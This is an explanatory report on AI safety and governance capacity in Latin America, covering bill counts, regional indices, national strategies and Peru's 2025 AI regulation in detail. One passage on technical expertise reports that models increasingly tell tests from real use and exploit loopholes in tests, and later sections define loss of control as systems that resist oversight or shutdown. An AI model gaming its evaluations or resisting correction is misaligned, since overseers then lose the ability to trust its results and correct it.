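# AI safety expertise in Latin America: policies, institutions and training programmes

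## What AI safety expertise is and how it reached Latin America

AI safety is research and policy aimed at preventing serious harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems, including loss of human control over advanced ones. An engineer who checks whether a chatbot would help a novice make a biological weapon works on AI safety, and so does an official who drafts a rule requiring companies to run that check. Few people in Latin America do this work. They belong to ministries, university centres, volunteer groups and small non-profits, and most of the systems that concern them come from companies in the United States and China.

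People use the word "safety" to mean different things. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a scientific assessment written with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, defines a safe system as one that is unlikely to cause harm through misuse or malfunction. It covers only risks at the frontier of AI capability, and drops the bias, privacy, copyright and environmental questions that the 2025 edition covered. *Regional cooperation crucial for AI safety and governance in Latin America* (Levy Daniel, 2025) uses the term more broadly. It counts transparency duties, documentation and impact assessments among the safety requirements in the region's bills, so a bill can have a whole section on safety without addressing loss of control.

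Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on a very large scale. The usual example is an AI-assisted biological attack. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their own tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. The other standard example is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. Both worries centre on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as the newest ones behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

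AI governance is a broader term that covers the laws, institutions, standards and agreements that steer how people build and use AI, from a hospital's purchasing standard to an international treaty. Much of the Latin American debate concerns risk-based regulation, which sorts AI uses into risk levels and attaches heavier duties to higher levels. Most of the region's bills draw on the European Union's AI Act, which has four levels: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal.

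Policy capacity is a government's ability to analyse an issue, write workable rules, enforce them and negotiate abroad, which takes staff, money and legal powers. An AI regulator, for example, needs engineers who can read a developer's test results and lawyers who can fine the developer, as well as a statute. Some governments have also set up an AI safety institute, a public technical body that tests advanced models and advises government, usually without regulatory powers. Britain's AI Security Institute is an example. No Latin American government runs one.

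### Three kinds of expertise

Technical expertise is the ability to test and study models. A researcher with this skill might write several hundred dangerous requests in Portuguese, put them to a model and measure how often it refuses. Researchers also need to recognise when a good score means little, because a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions or tasks used to compare models) does not reliably predict how a model will behave in real use. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in the test.

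Policy expertise is the ability to write rules and to enforce them, which is harder. Levy Daniel describes a Costa Rican bill, drafted entirely by ChatGPT, that calls for periodic audits of algorithms but does not explain how to carry them out. To enforce such a requirement, officials must decide which systems it covers, what an auditor may inspect and what happens to a company that fails.

Diplomatic expertise is the ability to negotiate in international bodies. It includes knowing the technical vocabulary well enough to change a draft before its wording is settled, and keeping the same delegates on a subject long enough for others to listen to them.

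Peru's record suggests that a country can have one of these and lack another, since Peru had shown that it could legislate and negotiate on AI before it had shown that it could test or police AI models. Its Congress passed the region's first AI law in July 2023. Peru also took part in negotiating the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) describes as the first binding international instrument on the subject. Yet Peru, unlike Brazil, Chile and Mexico, is not on the list of countries that nominated experts to the advisory panel of the *International AI Safety Report*, a panel that only gives technical feedback. This is weak evidence, since a government may have capable researchers and not nominate them. But Levy Daniel also notes that civil society groups called Peru's law declarative because it named goals without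 concrete measures for reaching them.

Chile has a nominee on the panel, and Álvaro Soto, the founding director of its national AI centre, is a senior adviser to the report. But its government introduced an AI bill only in May 2024, ten months after Peru's law passed, and Chile is not among the five Latin American states that Okolo and Raji list as taking part in drafting the convention.

### A region that uses models built elsewhere

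Latin Americans use a good deal of AI but develop little of it. ECLAC, the United Nations economic commission for the region, put Latin America's share of global visits to AI websites at 14% in its *Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index ILIA 2025* (2025), above the region's share of the world's internet users. Bengio and colleagues estimate that adoption probably remains below 10% of the population across much of Latin America, as in much of Africa and Asia. Both figures can be true because a minority of heavy users can generate a lot of traffic. Business use is also uneven, with only 6.8% of small firms using AI, according to El Español's *Chile lidera la inteligencia artificial en América Latina* (2026), which draws on the index's 2026 edition.

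Latin American institutions train AI models, including a regional language model that Chile's national centre coordinates, but none of these is a frontier model. TeleSemana's *ILIA 2026* (2026), a trade-press account of the same edition, reports that Brazil has 92% of the region's computing capacity for AI and that Germany has 29 times as much as Brazil. The gap in funding is as wide. Pomares, in *AI Governance in Latin America*, compares Brazil's announced budget of US$4 billion for a four-year AI strategy, probably the largest public commitment in the region, with Stargate, a private American venture with a planned initial investment of US$100 billion and a target of US$500 billion by 2029. Colombia committed US$110 million over five years.

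Skilled people are less scarce than computers. TeleSemana reports that all 20 countries in the 2026 index offer master's programmes in AI, 14 offer doctorates, and 65% have at least one specialised research centre. Graduates could learn to test models for dangerous behaviour, though a degree in machine learning does not by itself teach that. However, Okolo and Raji point out that employers in countries like those of Latin America struggle to keep skilled people because large technology companies in richer countries offer higher salaries and better resources.

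Latin American governments have little direct control over the most important AI companies. They can refuse to buy a product, fine a local subsidiary or restrict a service, but they cannot easily decide what data a developer trains on, which tests it runs before release or when it withdraws a model, because the developer makes those decisions abroad and answers first to other governments.

Pomares argues that Latin American debate should concentrate on adopting AI and building applications, since the region will not create many foundation models (the large general-purpose models on which applications run). On this view, European-style rules are a poor fit, especially because Latin America lacks the dense institutions that support them in Europe. This is a good argument against copying Europe's duties for model developers, few of whom are in the region, but a weaker one against building the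 safety expertise to understand how models behave, because a model's faults affect adopters even if they had no part in developing it.

Procurement is the most practical case. In 24 Horas' *América Latina busca estrechar colaboración para dar impulso a la IA*, Marco Llinás, who directs ECLAC's division of productive and business development, defines digital sovereignty as a greater capacity to decide, so that countries can make informed technology purchases and avoid dependence on their suppliers. Before a health ministry signs a contract for a model to answer patients' questions, it needs someone who can test the model on those questions in the patients' own language, because otherwise it has only the vendor's figures.

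Some harms are also local, and foreign developers have less reason to look for them. Levy Daniel's examples are misleading answers from AI models in Spanish and the use of Latin Americans' personal data for training in countries with weaker data protection than the EU. Enforcement also requires expertise. Brazil's bill, which she highlights as the product of three years of discussion, calls for documentation and algorithmic impact assessments. Officials must be able to tell good assessments from bad ones for the assessments to protect anyone.

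The remaining reason is to gain a voice in international rules. Levy Daniel urges the region to join international safety discussions now, while participants are still settling the concepts and standards that will later affect everybody. Llinás wants Latin America to speak "con una sola voz" (with a single voice) there despite ideological differences. Those differences are large. When Levy Daniel wrote in February 2025, Brazil leaned towards regulation, while Argentina's government was advertising the lack of it to attract investors. A common position on narrower matters, such as tests in Spanish and Portuguese, looks easier to reach than one on regulation.

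### From the first strategies to 2026

National strategies came first. According to Pomares, Mexico produced one in 2018, Colombia and Argentina in 2019, Uruguay in 2020, and Chile, Peru and Brazil in 2021. Several were mostly aspirational. The Mexican and Argentine governments finished theirs shortly before leaving office, and neither strategy came into force. Peru did not develop its strategy further. Chile and Uruguay adjusted their strategies after a change of government but kept them. Pomares suggests that long and varied consultations may have helped these two strategies survive, which is plausible, but two cases are too few to confirm it.

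Work on catastrophic risk began separately, and largely outside government. The region's oldest groups and training programmes on the subject date from 2022. They used courses, fellowships, events and grants to bring people into the field, an approach known as field-building, and students made up much of their audience. The Buenos Aires community, which grew around the city's public university, is now probably the largest, with a couple of hundred members.

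In 2023 the official agenda split between AI ethics and the risks of the most advanced models. Ministers and senior officials from Latin America and the Caribbean met in Santiago that October and issued a declaration on AI ethics, based on UNESCO's principles and concerned with human rights, inclusion and the region's own needs. The following month Britain hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where governments discussed the risks of advanced models and commissioned what became the *International AI Safety Report*. The Santiago process continued in Montevideo in 2024 with a roadmap for joint action. Levy Daniel found that the roadmap did not address AI safety, so for a while the region's AI diplomacy included little discussion of frontier models.

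Generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content) meanwhile led governments to revisit their strategies. Chile revised its strategy in May 2024, Brazil announced a new one in July, Uruguay followed in December and Colombia in January 2025. Peru issued the detailed regulation for its 2023 law later in 2025. According to TeleSemana, 85% of the 20 countries in the 2026 index have a national AI strategy, but only Brazil and Colombia have money assigned to carry theirs out.

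The most recent step came on 2 December 2026, when a ministerial conference in São Paulo adopted eLAC2028, a digital and AI agenda with 36 objectives. La Estrella de Panamá's *América Latina pacta su hoja de ruta hacia la soberanía digital* (2026) says 24 countries approved the agenda and presents it as their attempt to stop being only consumers of technology.

Because there have been so many announcements, the region's expertise is best judged case by case, by asking who does the work, who pays, what it has produced and what has lasted. Asking who does the work separates institutions with staff from those that exist only on paper. Funding affects both independence and survival. A main funder of safety training in the region is Coefficient Giving, the US philanthropic organisation called Open Philanthropy until 2025, and a programme with one foreign donor can end when that donor's priorities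 change. A ministerial declaration and a published test of a model both count as products, but a regulator can do more with the test. Duration is the hardest standard to meet in a field this young, and two of the region's best-known training programmes, one with Brazilian founders and the other at a university in Mexico City, have already closed.

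## Laws, bills and government capacity across the region

Latin American legislatures have considered many AI bills and passed very few. *Desafíos regulatorios de la IA en Latam* (Fernández de Córdova, Forero and colleagues, 2025) counts 193 bills introduced in thirteen countries between 1 January 2021 and 15 September 2025. It was written by staff of Niubox, a consultancy with teams in Peru, Colombia and Ecuador, with help on the national chapters from law firms in several other countries. In the foreword, Niubox's founder complains of "tecnopánico" (technopanic), a regional tendency to turn to controls and penalties before incentives, and commits the firm to helping minimise regulatory risk. The count is still useful, but the commentary needs to be read with more caution because Niubox has a position in the debate.

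### 193 bills and a handful of laws

The Niubox team used official records to classify each bill by status, main theme and orientation, and excluded at least 29 shelved bills. Argentina (49) and Mexico (48) account for half of the total, followed by Peru (34), Brazil (21), Chile (14) and Colombia (13). The other seven countries have 14 between them, and Uruguay has none. These totals are only a rough measure of legislative activity. The chapter on Mexico reports more than 100 initiatives since 2024 alone, about twice the figure in the count. The count also gives a small amendment to a penal code the same weight as a government's general AI law.

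It is unclear how many bills became law. The tally by status lists nine in force and one awaiting promulgation, but only five of those in force are identified, one in El Salvador and four in Peru. One of the Peruvian four is a framework for digital trust that mentions AI only in passing and dates back to a 2020 emergency decree, before the counting period begins. The bill awaiting promulgation, a Colombian change to the criminal code, appears in the chapter on Colombia as a law signed in July 2025. On any of these figures, at most about one bill in twenty had passed. Of the rest, 120 were under discussion and 63 had not reached a debate. Only Peru and El Salvador had a general AI law in force.

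Crime is the most common subject, with 40 bills that create offences or raise penalties for acts such as sexual deepfakes, impersonation and fraud. Another 37 propose a general legal framework, and 25 would set up commissions, institutes, observatories or agencies. Education and training account for 17, promotion of the technology for 13, and consumer protection and intellectual property for seven each. The themes used to classify the bills don't include testing models or catastrophic risk, so a bill on either would have been counted under "general framework" or "other".

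Fernández de Córdova and colleagues classify 114 bills (59%) as regulatory, 51 as enabling and 28 as mixed, and conclude that fear drives the region's agenda, but the figures do not quite support that. The regulatory category covers bills whose main purpose is to impose obligations, restrictions or controls, so it presumably includes most of the 40 criminal bills. Yet a longer sentence for making a sexual deepfake, for example, places no burden on companies that build or sell AI. The researchers also note that many of the acts these bills target were already illegal, which makes the bills look more like politically easy measures than technopanic.

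### The European template

The EU's AI Act, the basis for most of the general bills, sorts applications by risk and also places duties on the developers of general-purpose models. It presumes that such a model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. The developer must then test the model adversarially, assess the risks and report serious incidents.

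Latin American bills borrow the EU AI Act's rules for applications but largely omit its rules for models. Chile's bill has four risk levels much like the EU's. The Colombian government's bill of July 2025 sorts systems into critical risk, high risk, transparency risk and minimal or no risk, and requires impact assessments and human supervision. Brazil's bill, most of Panama's proposals and the broader Mexican ones also borrow the EU's risk classes. The number of new bills peaked in the second half of 2024, just after the EU adopted its Act. The Act's influence is clear from the similarity of the texts more than from this timing.

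Legislators with few specialist staff can adapt the EU's AI Act with far less work than writing their own law, and no other text of comparable scope was available. Adapting it well is harder. Chile's drafters dropped the compulsory checks that high-risk systems must pass in Europe before they go on sale. In Panama, by contrast, several proposals would have public bodies certify systems in advance, and Fernández de Córdova and colleagues object that nobody had asked whether those bodies had the staff or the technical knowledge. This is their best argument against copying the Act, and it does not depend on their view of regulation. The EU has amended the Act through a 2026 package called the Digital Omnibus, so a bill that follows the 2024 text may no longer match the current version.

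*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reviews the arguments over whether a government can benefit from European AI rules without passing its own. Companies that rebuilt their data systems to comply with Europe's privacy law had little reason to keep a weaker version for other markets, but an AI developer can sell the same model everywhere and give the full risk documentation only to European customers. The counter-argument is that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models apply to the model itself, and making a separate version for each market would cost too much. If both arguments are right, Latin Americans may get safer models because of the EU's rules, but their officials may not get the documentation they need to check them.

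### Are there any rules on frontier risk?

In June 2026, one author who had searched the main AI laws and bills of Brazil, Chile, Peru, Mexico and Colombia reported finding no compute threshold, no provision on loss of control and no working AI safety institute. One person searching alone could easily have missed something. Schwab and colleagues provide a partial check. Their study covers twenty "middle powers", jurisdictions that host no frontier developer but matter as markets or rule-makers, including Brazil, Chile and Peru. The team read the primary texts, recorded the absence of a rule as a finding, and asked outside experts to verify the results. Their data run to 30 July 2026.

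The two searches agree on the compute threshold. Seventeen of the twenty jurisdictions define general-purpose AI or a related class such as generative AI. Fifteen of these describe only the technology or the content it produces, while the other two, the EU and South Korea, add a test based on a model's capability, such as the amount of computation used to train it. Peru has no definition. On safety institutes, Schwab and colleagues found bodies that evaluate AI in eleven jurisdictions, including Britain, Canada, India, Japan and Singapore, but found none in Latin America.

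Whether the region's laws and bills cover loss of control depends more on how the term is defined. Schwab and colleagues use it for systems that people cannot reliably correct, interrupt or shut down, or that resist oversight or repeatedly improve themselves. They found no prohibition of such systems in Brazil, Chile or Peru. Their results on risk assessment are less decisive, because eleven risk assessment provisions name loss of control and only five are identifiably European, so one of the others could be Brazilian. Many Latin American bills require human supervision of high-risk systems, but this covers loss of control only on a generous reading. A rule that a bank employee must be able to overturn an automated loan decision, for example, does not require anyone to find out whether a model would resist being switched off.

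Brazil's bill comes closest to frontier regulation. It covers general-purpose models, systemic risk and serious incidents, but lets sectoral authorities set the deadline for reporting incidents. The June claim therefore holds for Brazil, Chile and Peru on thresholds and institutes, and probably on loss of control. For Colombia and Mexico, it is still based on a single search. Nobody appears to have checked the dozens of minor bills in Buenos Aires and Mexico City, though a compute threshold in a bill that is never debated would change little.

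Like Latin American countries, Britain, Japan and Canada have no compute threshold in law. A threshold in Chile or Colombia would apply to no domestic developer, but it would give a regulator grounds to demand test results from a foreign company that sells a very capable model there. The regulator would then need staff who could interpret those results.

### Old institutions with a new task

Those people would mostly work in institutions that existed before they took on AI. Schwab and colleagues identified 144 public bodies across their sample with a part in governing general-purpose AI. Only 31 were created for AI. The other 113, nearly four in five, were older bodies, mostly ministries, sectoral regulators and data-protection authorities. Of these, 84 had a formal AI mandate, while 29 had no such mandate but had come to deal with AI in their ordinary work.

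Relying on an existing agency to oversee AI has worked at least once in Latin America. A Chilean expert told Schwab and colleagues that the national consumer agency had recommended transparency about AI in commerce, and that chatbots on Chilean shopping sites now identify themselves as AI, although industry resisted at first. The agency needed no AI law because it already dealt with these companies. In Brazil, the council that supervises the courts requires them to report adverse events involving generative AI within 72 hours, and the electoral court regulates synthetic campaign material.

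The drawback is that an old institution tracks only the problems that fall within its original task. A data-protection authority will hear about a chatbot that leaks medical records but may never hear about one that gives dangerous laboratory advice, because no personal data has leaked. Creating a new body does not solve the problem by itself, since only four of the 31 new bodies have enforcement powers and none of the four is Latin American. El Salvador, which is outside the sample, created a national AI agency, but its role is mainly promotional.

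### What the capacity measures count

Two indices and one diagnostic exercise are meant to measure how prepared governments are. Chile's national AI centre, CENIA, produces the regional index, ILIA, with ECLAC. The 2026 edition scores countries out of 100 on three dimensions: enabling factors such as infrastructure, data and skills; research, development and adoption; and governance. It adds the affordability of paid generative AI tools and measures computing capacity and professional skills in more detail than before. *Chile lidera por cuarto año índice latinoamericano de IA* (Corvalán, 2026) reports that Chile has come first in all four editions. A Chilean institution helps to produce the ranking, but this is less of a concern because outside researchers also place Chile near the top.

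The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) is a human-rights-based index from the Global Center on AI Governance in South Africa. Experts in 135 countries looked for public evidence of laws, strategies, government programmes and civil society activity between November 2023 and September 2025. The index groups this evidence into five dimensions: inclusion, ethics and sustainability, labour and skills, trust and safety, and the state's own use of AI. Within each dimension, government policy counts for 60% of the score, civil society engagement for 10% and background conditions such as the rule of law for 30%.

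The final score is the average of the five dimensions, reduced by a penalty if the government has used AI in ways that pose unacceptable risks, such as mass biometric surveillance. One documented category of misuse multiplies the score by 0.96, two by 0.93, and four or more by 0.90. Brazil's five dimensions average 68.1, which a multiplier of 0.93 reduces to 63.3. The deduction is small, and the authors acknowledge that a government guilty of serious violations could still score fairly well.

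The table shows the ILIA scores listed in Acento's *Chile, Brasil y Uruguay lideran América Latina y Caribe en inteligencia artificial* (2026), the scores from Adams and colleagues, and Niubox's count of bills.

| Country | ILIA 2026 | Global Index 2026 | Global Index, policy only | AI bills, 2021 to September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 68.4 | 63.3 | 68.6 | 21 |
| Chile | 71.4 | 61.9 | 64.9 | 14 |
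| Uruguay | 67.0 | 57.0 | 53.6 | 0 |
| Colombia | 56.8 | 54.7 | 55.1 | 13 |
| Costa Rica | 56.0 | 52.3 | 47.9 | 4 |
| Peru | 52.7 | 50.1 | 48.5 | 34 |
| Dominican Republic | 45.1 | 47.9 | 48.6 | outside the count |
| Argentina | 55.6 | 34.3 | 20.4 | 49 |
| Mexico | 52.0 | 28.0 | 15.6 | 48 |

The same five countries lead both rankings, but Argentina and Mexico do far worse on the *Global Index* than on ILIA. ILIA counts researchers, infrastructure and use of the technology, which both countries have, while the *Global Index* depends mostly on what the government has adopted and carried out. This is also why the Dominican Republic ranks below both countries on ILIA but above them on the *Global Index*. The number of bills is a poor guide to a government's capacity, since Argentina and Mexico have the most bills and the lowest policy scores, while Uruguay has no bills and a respectable score.

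Where a government in the Global South had a framework on a topic, Adams and colleagues found some evidence of implementation in only 45% of cases. Training was the most common implementation activity worldwide. Seventy countries had run courses or workshops to carry out a framework, and 28 had an independent oversight body. In South and Central America, binding rules covered about 15% of the policy areas in the index, and non-binding documents covered another 29%. Only 13 countries in the Global South had any rule or initiative on disclosing the government's own algorithms, and eight of them were Latin American, including Argentina, Colombia, Costa Rica and Uruguay.

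In UNESCO's readiness assessment, a local team uses a standard questionnaire to review a country's laws, institutions, research, economy and infrastructure, then recommends changes. The assessment does not rank countries. Chile was the first country to complete one, and Brazil, the Dominican Republic, Ecuador, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay have followed. In Ecuador, the graduate institute FLACSO led the work with support from the UN Development Programme and the telecommunications ministry, and consulted universities, companies and civil society. The assessment's effect depends on whether the government uses the results. Chile worked with UNESCO on its revised 2024 strategy. In Mexico, where UNESCO presented its findings in July 2024, Fernández de Córdova and colleagues saw little influence on legislation.

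The indices measure the supply of AI talent better than its loss. The share of countries with a specialised AI research centre rose by seven percentage points between the last two editions of ILIA, and 11 of the 20 countries now include AI in school curricula, according to TeleSemana. La Estrella de Panamá's *¿Qué lugar ocupa Panamá en inteligencia artificial?* (2026) reports that, according to the index, there is still a shortage of specialists. None of these figures measures emigration. A country's count of doctoral programmes could rise every year even if most of the graduates left to work abroad. Measuring the loss would require tracking where graduates work. Understanding what it means for AI safety would also require separating people who can evaluate a model from the much larger number who can build an application with one.

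An index also cannot show whether an agency can examine a model. Peru scores 50.1 on the *Global Index*, above South Korea (47.7) and Singapore (45.2). Yet Schwab and colleagues found a body that evaluates AI in each of those two countries and no provision on evaluating general-purpose AI in Peru. Adams and colleagues state that the index does not assess individual AI systems. It gives points for a safety framework, its legal force, its budget and the body responsible for it, and a ministry can have all of these without employing anyone who has tested a model. Schwab and colleagues' work has the same limit, because they recorded each body's legal powers but not its staff or technical ability. Better evidence would be a test that the agency had published, or a case in which it had found a fault that the developer missed.

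### Six national approaches

Argentina has many AI initiatives, but no body is clearly in charge of them. Its 2019 AI plan lapsed with a change of government, and different offices have since acted separately. An interministerial panel on AI and a set of ethical recommendations for public bodies both date from 2023. In 2024 the security ministry created a unit to apply AI to policing, and the agency for access to public information, which also handles data protection, issued a voluntary guide on transparency. An education programme followed in 2025. President Javier Milei's government has promoted the country to AI investors by citing its energy, climate and skilled people. By September 2025, none of the nearly fifty AI bills in Congress had made significant progress.

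Mexico had not replaced its lapsed AI strategy by September 2025. Its new Agency for Digital Transformation and Telecommunications could take the lead, and has announced a national AI laboratory. Congress has considered bills on subjects ranging from copyright and deepfakes to health care, but has not agreed on a text. Some of the bills would first give Congress the power to legislate on AI for the whole country. Mexican civil society scores higher for engagement on the *Global Index* than Chile's, so the weakness seems to stem more from the state than from a lack of public interest.

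Colombia has maintained an AI policy through changes of government, though with interruptions. Its main instruments are the policy documents of CONPES, the national council for economic and social policy. The 2019 document set out 14 principles for AI and came with more than 121 billion pesos of public investment in digital transformation, but it was implemented unevenly and soon became outdated as the technology advanced. A later government replaced it in 2025 with a strategy that, unusually for the region, has assigned funding. From 2023, Congress had more than nine AI bills before it, and in 2024 it set up a joint committee of both chambers to combine them. The law that passed, in July 2025, raises the fine for impersonation by up to a third if the offender used AI.

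Uruguay and Costa Rica have relied more on strategies than on bills. Uruguay's digital government agency, AGESIC, led work on the country's current strategy, which runs to 2030 and follows an earlier one that continued through a change of government. Uruguay had no pending AI bill in September 2025, when it became the first country in Latin America to sign the Council of Europe's convention on AI. It also has the region's highest *Global Index* score for the state's own use of AI. Uruguay is the region's best evidence that steady administration can achieve more than a large number of bills, although it is small and already had strong public institutions.

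Costa Rica's science and telecommunications ministry, MICITT, published an AI strategy for 2024 to 2027, the first in Central America, with health, the bioeconomy and decarbonisation as priorities. In September 2025 the legislature had four AI bills before it, all at an early stage, and the newest dealt with AI in elections. The country kept its fifth place in ILIA this year (Murillo, 2026, *Costa Rica mantiene quinto lugar en índice regional de IA*). It has been more prominent abroad than its size suggests, because it and Spain jointly led the UN negotiations on a global framework for AI governance.

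The Dominican Republic gets less attention than the other five countries, and the Niubox team left it out of their count. Its national AI strategy dates from 2023 and has not yet been through a change of government, which the Argentine and Mexican strategies did not survive. Adams and colleagues found that the country is one of only 15 in the world with both a policy and a government initiative on public procurement of AI.

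## Peru and El Salvador: AI laws already in force

Peru and El Salvador are the only Latin American countries with a general AI law in force, and their approaches are nearly opposite. Peru wrote detailed duties and put an existing government office in charge of them. El Salvador created a new agency to promote AI, but by June 2026 it had not issued the rules needed to apply its law.

### From principles to a regulation

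Peru's Law 31814 of July 2023 is a short statute that promotes the use of AI. It lists principles, including a risk-based approach to security, names a national authority and requires the government to write a regulation. A speaker in the debate recorded in the Congreso de la República's *Ley que promueve el uso de la inteligencia artificial* (2023) called it a first step that would not cover the whole subject. Levy Daniel reported the complaint that the law was merely declarative, which was fair at the time because the law did not specify what companies had to do.

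The regulation took more than two years. The government published a draft in 2024 and held another consultation that November and December. The prime minister's office issued the final text, *Decreto Supremo 115-2025-PCM* (Presidencia del Consejo de Ministros, 2025), on 9 September 2025. The regulation has 36 articles and took effect on 22 January 2026, according to a client alert from the law firm Osterling, *Entra en vigencia el Reglamento sobre el uso de la Inteligencia Artificial* (2026).

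The decree classifies uses of AI rather than AI models. It bans some uses as improper, attaches duties to high-risk uses and treats the rest as an acceptable risk, subject to general principles. Using a language model to draft advertisements would normally be an acceptable risk, but using the same model to choose between job applicants is high risk.

The decree bans using AI to manipulate people's decisions, autonomous lethal capability in civilian life, and mass surveillance that is disproportionate or has no legal basis. It also bans using AI to infer ethnicity or political opinions from biometric data, or to predict from someone's personality that they will commit a crime. It restricts real-time biometric identification in public places, but allows it for preliminary investigations of a long list of crimes, including murder, kidnapping, aggravated robbery and illegal mining.

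CELE, the free-expression research centre at the University of Palermo in Buenos Aires, considers that list too long. Its *La regulación de la inteligencia artificial en el Perú* (2026) points out that the decree does not require a judge's prior authorisation, so the police could justify identifying people at a protest if some of them were under investigation. CELE's claim that the transparency duties fall mainly on companies is weaker, because the decree's definitions of developer and implementer include public bodies and its timetable explicitly applies the transparency article to them.

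Little in the decree concerns catastrophic risk. One of its principles is that people must be able to correct or stop AI systems. Its high-risk list ends with a general category for uses that endanger life, safety or rights and are very hard for people to supervise, which an official could apply to an autonomous agent. But the decree does not require anyone to test a general-purpose model for dangerous capabilities before releasing it. Defence and national security uses are exempt if they respect principles such as proportionality and accountability.

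### Duties and deadlines

Public bodies have the heavier duties. They must analyse the impact of a high-risk system on fundamental rights before they develop or deploy it, and audit the security of any AI system before deployment and throughout its use. They must also adopt an AI policy, follow the management standard ISO/IEC 42001 when they develop systems, and publish the source code of publicly funded systems.

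Companies must adopt internal policies and, for high-risk systems, keep records and provide human oversight. Article 32 of the decree makes impact analysis voluntary for companies, and those that do it may receive official recognition. *IA en el Perú* (León Pacheco, 2025), a report for the Peruvian digital rights group Hiperderecho, instead lists impact analysis among companies' obligations.

The duties apply in stages, counted from the day after publication.

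| Deadline | Public bodies | Companies, by the sector where they use AI |
|---|---|---|
| September 2026 | Executive, Congress, courts, autonomous constitutional bodies | Health, education, justice, security, economy and finance |
| September 2027 | Regional governments, public universities, social health insurance, state-owned companies | Transport, commerce, labour |
| September 2028 | Municipalities of types A to C in the official classification | Production, agriculture, energy, mining |
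| September 2029 | None | All other uses |

The decree gives small companies two years to comply and microenterprises three. Its duties are optional for municipalities of types D to G, depending on their resources.

### A bank's credit-scoring system

For example, a large private bank in Lima might buy a model that scores loan applicants and reject anyone below a cut-off. The decree gives duties both to the company that trained the model, as the developer, and to the bank, as the implementer.

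Under Article 24, using AI to assess people's credit is high risk unless the purpose is to detect financial fraud. If a bank uses one model for both and is unsure how to classify it, it can consult the Secretariat of Government and Digital Transformation (SGTD), the office within the Presidencia that acts as the national AI authority. Article 23 bans systems that evaluate or classify people if the results are discriminatory and violate fundamental rights, so a credit-scoring system that shut out one ethnic group might be illegal.

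The bank's deadline was 10 September 2026, a date Montezuma (2026) highlighted that week in the column *Tablero digital 2026*. The bank must now keep an up-to-date record of how the system works, its data sources, the algorithm's logic and the expected social and ethical effects. Before applicants use the system, the bank must tell them in plain language what it is for and what kinds of decisions it can make. A trained employee must be able to stop, correct or overrule the system.

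If the system's decision affects an applicant's human rights, the bank must also explain the main factors behind it. The decree does not settle whether an ordinary loan refusal meets that condition. The bank need not do the impact analysis, but if it does, it must keep the documents for at least three years. A state-owned bank would have to do the analysis but has until September 2027 to comply.

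The bank does not need official approval before using the model, and it does not have to file its records anywhere. SGTD can ask for information to verify compliance and can send recommendations or technical alerts. A rejected applicant can raise an alert on a government website or complain directly to the data protection authority or to Indecopi, the competition and consumer agency. If SGTD learns of a breach, it refers the case to the responsible authority.

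The bank can be penalised only if it has also broken another law. Misusing personal data can bring sanctions under the data protection law, but the decree sets no penalty for merely failing to record the algorithm's logic. Aynosa (2026), in *IA y regulación en Perú*, a column for the business newspaper Gestión, warns companies of fines and the suspension of AI operations. The decree provides for neither, so an authority would need another legal basis, which for a bank might be financial regulation. A later bill in the Congreso de la República would amend Law 31814 to let authorities inspect for breaches and punish them under each sector's existing rules.

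### One office with many tasks

SGTD both supervises and promotes AI. It writes guidelines, issues binding interpretations of the rules, trains other public bodies on request, monitors banned and high-risk uses, and reports to a congressional committee every March. It is also supposed to run a sandbox, a controlled setting in which developers can test systems under relaxed rules. Article 2 of the decree requires each institution to pay for this work from its existing budget, "sin demandar recursos adicionales al Tesoro Público" (without requiring additional Treasury funds).

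The agencies that SGTD supervises also had gaps in data management. The decree relies on data governance officers to check the quality of the data behind AI systems, but León Pacheco cites a 2025 government survey in which only 11% of ministries had one. A draft government strategy put the state's average maturity in managing data at 1.88 on a scale from 1 to 5. In July 2025, 96 of 378 public entities had not opened an account on the national open data platform. León Pacheco concludes that Peru was the first country in the region to regulate AI, but did so before it had the data infrastructure to apply its rules.

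In 2026 the government approved some of the required documents, first a data governance strategy (Gobierno del Perú, *Del dato abierto a la evidencia, la innovación y la inteligencia artificial*) and then a national AI strategy for 2026 to 2030. The state news agency Andina reported in *Peru* (2026) that the resolution approving the AI strategy appeared on 1 May, four months before the deadline. The strategy had still been long delayed, as a draft had existed since 2021. In 2024 the Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, a research group on catastrophic risk, warned that having so many rules and no official strategy risked "rhetorical regulation" (cited by Fernández de Córdova and colleagues).

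SGTD also had to approve ethical guidelines within 180 working days, by about mid-2026. One web search and one news search found no sign of them, but that is too little searching to conclude that SGTD missed the deadline.

There is better evidence of activity in individual agencies. A database at the Universidad de los Andes in Colombia records that Peru's public pensions office, ONP, adopted an AI policy in 2026 that covers all its staff and includes an AI management system. The university reports that the energy regulator, Osinergmin, also adopted a binding policy, with provisions on human oversight and training. A resolution by the tax agency, SUNAT (2026), records that its digital government committee met in June to carry out the role the decree gives such committees.

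These agencies already had systems to supervise. The Presidencia del Consejo de Ministros' *Catálogo de aplicaciones con inteligencia artificial en el Estado peruano*, which predates the regulation, lists a chatbot at the migration agency and an education ministry tool that predicts pupils' performance so that schools can step in early. The prediction tool could now be high risk, because the decree classes AI that evaluates children's learning as high risk unless it only supplements teachers' judgement. If so, the ministry has had to meet the full public-sector duties since September.

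Peru's rules are still unsettled. Indecopi has used AI in some investigations, and in July 2026 a report from the prime minister's office reopened a dispute over whether it may do so in proceedings that lead to sanctions. *Uso de IA en procesos sancionadores* (Rosales Diaz, 2026) found specialists divided on whether current law allows it. The decree also directs people with complaints about AI to Indecopi, among other agencies, so Indecopi may have to judge practices that resemble its own.

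SGTD's workload has meanwhile grown. In September Peru and the United States signed a three-year memorandum on AI, which SGTD will coordinate with the US ambassador, according to Gestión's *Estados Unidos y Perú acuerdan cooperación en IA* (2026). Montezuma noted that the government was also asking Congress that month for powers to legislate on cybersecurity and digital governance.

### El Salvador's agency for promoting AI

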